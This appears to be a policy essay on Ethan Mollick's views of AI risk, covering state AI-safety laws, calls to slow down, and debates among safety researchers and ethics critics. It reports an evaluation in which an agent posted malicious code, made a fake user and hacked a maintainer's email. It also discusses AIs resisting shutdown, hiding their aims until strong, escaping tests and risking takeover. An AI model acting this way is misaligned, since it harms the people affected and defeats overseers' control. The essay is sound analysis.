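California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It also requires published frameworks and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It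 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Incident reports give regulators the information they need to react. The deadlines differ by a factor of five, but the definition of an incident probably matters more. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape in which a model breaks into a website and hurts nobody could fall outside both definitions, although regulators should hear about near misses like this.

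The frameworks and audits are rules set in advance, but fairly mild ones. California lets developers write much of their own framework, so a company can comply by publishing a weak plan. These duties also do little to threaten the experimentation Mollick wants to protect, since a teacher or a small startup has nothing to file. He could support all three laws and still favor fast regulation.

The federal government has shown that it can regulate AI quickly without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, as Lawfare recounted that October, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

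Few regulators have moved faster, but Mollick also asked for responses "by experts", and companies need to know what the government expects. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, but doing so would have worsened its relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer blames legislators for not acting in time. To react quickly and predictably, a government has to give someone the staff, legal powers and criteria before an emergency, which requires some legislation.

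### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, the debate shifted to much stronger advance rules. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post got 159 million views, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

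Within days, the heads of the companies were asking for a slowdown themselves. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes Dario Amodei's plan for governments and AI companies to coordinate one, eventually including authoritarian governments. Independent evaluators would get offices, badges and laptops inside the labs, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing development, but some other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that they couldn't ensure safety on their own.

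According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had already written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development, but Anthropic wouldn't slow or pause alone. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by December, Amodei was proposing a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Newton grants that critics can reasonably accuse the AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and trying to shape regulation in their favour. Still, the proposed evaluators inside the labs would help fast regulation as well as a slowdown, because outsiders could learn of a near miss without waiting for the company to announce it.

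Mollick's view of these proposals is unclear. No response from him to the September calls, or to two earlier ones, is easily found. The first, a 2023 open letter, asked labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as Murray recounts for the University of California. The second, a 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. When Mills asked him in November 2026 about researchers who were warning about AI, his published answer didn't mention slowing down, but she hadn't asked about that.

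None of this shows that he opposes a pause or has never discussed one. He had an opportunity to discuss one on 17 December 2025, when he gave evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The other witness in that session was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people won't be able to control superintelligence.

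## How does his view compare with those of safety researchers and AI-ethics critics?

Many AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI under human control, share Yampolskiy's pessimism about doing so. Mollick agrees with them that the danger is worth worrying about. AI-ethics critics stress harms that AI already causes, such as bias, labour exploitation and the concentration of power in a few companies, and many of them share his complaint that extinction gets too much attention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a view closer to his than either camp's.

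| | Mollick | Safety researchers | AI-ethics critics | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the main danger? | Many smaller harms, with extinction possible | Losing control of a superintelligence | Powerful organisations using AI to exploit people | Harms that build up as organisations use AI |
| Who can act on it? | Managers, teachers, workers, governments | AI labs and governments | Workers, the public, lawmakers | Organisations that use AI, and their regulators |
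| When should rules come? | Quickly, as harms appear | Before anyone builds a superintelligence | Now, for present harms | Mostly when people put AI to use |
| Should people use the tools? | Yes, to learn what they can do | It hardly affects the main danger | Often not | Yes, with safeguards |

People within each camp also disagree with each other, sometimes by a lot.

### Why good users can't fix a misaligned superintelligence

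In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. *Book Review*, an admiring review, agrees but says only that it probably would.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with how AI is made. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well in training, rather than writing down its aims, and many different aims can produce the same scores. The two writers compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it helped them survive, but people then invented sweeteners with no calories.

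Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's example of an AI pursuing a goal in ways nobody wanted. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human got in the way, the agent created a fake user to support its request and hacked the email of the person who maintained the code.

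In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) explains why more intelligence could make this worse. An AI with almost any aim has reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its aim. If it understands that people would shut it down for this, it also has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to win. Mollick's conjurer judges an AI by its results, but an AI hiding its aims would also produce good results.

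The danger from a misaligned superintelligence also differs from his "many small catastrophes" in how individual choices add up. If 90% of companies decide not to spy on their workers, most workers are safe. But a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe even if only one organisation is careless. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 organisations each run a copy and each has a 99.9% chance of containing it. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one fails.

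Ordinary users may not get a choice. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano explains how even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control.

He gave his starkest warning on 9 November 2026, a week after Axios published Mollick's interview. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as telling a Toronto audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die.

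He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. He told Patel that the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%. A steady 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). His coin-flip estimate is higher because it assumes nobody slows down, and because he thinks much of the danger comes after the first year.

Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. He wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from thieves. "I think they should stop that right now," he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, and their institute, MIRI, includes a draft treaty in the online resources for their book. The book suggests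 that no one should have more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Mollick prefers to react as harms appear, which is far from either proposal.

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The third question best supports Mollick's position, because small failures in that period could teach regulators how to prevent large ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those lessons would apply to an AI strong enough to defeat humanity, and nobody can safely test whether they would.

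### What the safety side says about him

The AI-safety camp seems to have published little criticism of Mollick himself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, takes extinction very seriously, but no detailed critique of Mollick by him is easily found.

The LessWrong review *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* more directly criticises Mollick's reasons for leaving existential risk aside. The reviewer paraphrases them as "it is very uncertain" and "discussing it is disempowering". The reviewer enjoys Mollick's posts and doesn't mind a book that is mostly about other things. By the reviewer's analogy, an author can write about air pollution and wildfires without covering climate change, but it would be odd to skip climate change because it is disempowering. The reviewer thinks that talk of AI risk could galvanise people instead, since Mollick already urges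 readers to get involved in smaller AI issues before others decide for them, and largely the same companies are involved in those issues and in existential risk.

The reviewer is right that Mollick treats the two cases differently without a good reason. A parent can write to a legislator about AI labs as easily as about AI in schools. But the evidence on what moves people to act favours Mollick. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. That was ten months before Coxon's resignation post went viral, so the result may be out of date, although people who read the post didn't necessarily act on it.

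### Should critics use AI?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject much of what Mollick and the safety researchers agree on. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) argues that "AI" is mostly a marketing term for several kinds of automation. In their view, companies use it to take people's work without consent and to make jobs worse, while people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both make the products sound more powerful than they are. They encourage people to question, refuse and mock AI products.

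Mollick told WBUR in July 2025 that worries about how companies train AI and where their data comes from are "very legitimate". But he worried that "people who would be intentional critics of AI just sit it out". He thinks people can only discover what AI is good or bad at by using it.

He is right on judging what AI can do, since a critic who last tried a chatbot in 2023 would be badly wrong about its abilities. He is less convincing on ethical objections, since people can object to how a product is made without using it.

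He also said that people who use AI end up liking it, and cited a survey in which teachers who used it saved six hours a week. But teachers who find AI useful are more likely to keep using it, so the survey doesn't show that doubters would like it too. Even if they did, that wouldn't settle whether the company had a right to its training data.

Bender and other ethics critics also object to describing software as a person. Their objection applies to Mollick, whether or not they had him in mind. He told a Knowledge at Wharton audience in 2024 that the best way to work with AI is to "treat it like a person", though users must remember that it is a "software process". In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, Mollick admits that this carries "real risks". When he writes that an AI "thinks" or "decides", he means it as a metaphor, which he thinks makes AI easier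 to use.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, describes two dangers of talking about AI as if it were a person. Users may give an AI more authority than it deserves, and organisations may hide the human decisions behind it. Mollick's remark that the ominous tone of his book trailer "was the AI's decision, not mine" is a small example of the second. A developer trained the model, and Mollick gave it the job with little guidance. If a bank said that refusing a loan was the AI's decision, the customer would have nobody to blame. Mollick's habit of talking this way fits poorly with his main message, that people get to choose.

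However, avoiding the metaphor can also mislead. When an agent makes hundreds of choices that no human reviews, attributing them all to the user overstates the user's control. The clearest description includes both what the AI did and who allowed it to act.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks appear "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", which gives people and institutions many chances to shape them. Their argument is close to Mollick's, but it better explains why so many people have a say.

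They are more doubtful of sudden change. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing but its effects on society to be gradual, because organisations have to change how they work and governments have to change laws. They don't think recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence, since an AI can't remove those outside obstacles by improving its own design. Mollick leaves open how far self-improvement will go. Narayanan has since acknowledged, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that AI is advancing very rapidly in AI research.

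They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. By contrast, no measurement today can rule out nuclear war. This distinction is useful, but it's a reason to do the research quickly rather than to worry less in the meantime, just as astronomers didn't ignore YR4 while its chance of impact was 2%.

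Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will catch dangerous AIs before trusting them with much. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws, so its owners shut it down and redesign it. This would not catch an AI that behaves well until it has power. They consider such deception an engineering problem, which developers can address by monitoring AIs and examining their internals. The escapes of summer 2026 are a harder case for them because the models got out during tests, before what most people would call deployment. They could answer that a model with a route to the internet is already in use, and that the strict limits on access they recommend are the right defence.

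In their essay, they are also more practical than Mollick about control. They agree that people can't check everything an AI does, and they warn that human approval of every step can become a formality. Instead, they recommend audits, monitoring that alerts a human when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers that stop the system automatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining their view with the expectation of imminent superintelligence can produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The warning seems to fit Mollick, whose view Mills calls "an intellectual middle", although it isn't inconsistent to be unsure which of two views is right. Being unsure is harder when the two views lead to opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful models widely available, so that no company or government controls them all, while safety researchers fear releasing something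 that nobody can recall. Someone in Mollick's position can support measures that help in both cases, such as transparency, incident monitoring and research, but will still have to decide whether the most capable models should be released openly.

### Is existential risk "stealing all the attention"?

Ethics critics had long made the complaint that Mollick made in November 2026. Häggström quotes one critic who says that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that calls "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

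Some critics suspect that companies talk about extinction to distract people from more immediate harms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere warnings can still draw attention away from other subjects. The evidence doesn't refute Mollick, because he doesn't accuse anyone of plotting.

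In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats, another read about immediate harms, another read about benefits, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar.

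The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these were within ten years and how big the impact would be. The existential headlines increased belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group, were:

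| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 increase was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The 0.42 drop, the only result that supports the distraction theory, was borderline and disappeared in the third study, which was larger and asked each person about every outcome instead of one per category. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

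This is good evidence against the idea that scary headlines make individuals forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about attention in Mollick's sense. A person can rate every danger as serious, but newspapers have limited front-page space and senators have limited time for hearings. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with the months of alarm in late 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* observes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

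Häggström argues that even there the two fields needn't compete, because interest in one can increase the total. Suppose a newspaper runs ten AI stories a week, two about extinction and eight about present harms. If extinction stories rise to five and the total stays at ten, stories about present harms fall to five. If the total doubles to 20 and half are about extinction, stories about present harms rise to ten, though ethics critics could still feel crowded out because their share falls from 80% to 50%.

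He cites two early studies that suggest attention to AI safety can increase support for AI ethics. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose after extinction became a major news story in spring 2023. In an experiment, Friedrich found that people who had read about AI safety gave more support to work on ethics problems. Grunewald's result can't show what caused the rise, because ChatGPT had just increased general interest in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes that interest as a simpler explanation for the growth in both AI investment and existential worry. Häggström, who says he sympathizes mostly with the safety side, calls the evidence inconclusive.

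State AI bills in 2025, before the alarm of September 2026, covered present harms such as deepfakes as well as rogue AI, so "all the attention" was an exaggeration, at least for state legislatures. It is an open question whether discussion of extinction has since displaced other subjects in Congress or the news, but somebody could answer it by counting hearings and articles.

Häggström also thinks the two camps should be allies, because both need companies to control their AIs. A developer that can't reliably stop its model from insulting people has little hope of controlling a superintelligence. Independent audits and incident reports would help with both problems.

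Even if existential risk takes attention from jobs and schools, that is bad only if the attention would do more good there. Häggström quotes the ethics critic Meredith Whittaker, who calls existential risk a "ghost story". If she's right, time spent on it is mostly wasted. Mollick can't use her argument, because he thinks the danger is worth worrying about and doesn't know who is right. He would need to show that another hour of a senator's time does more good on jobs than on a risk Christiano puts at about 50%, and he didn't try to in the Axios interview.
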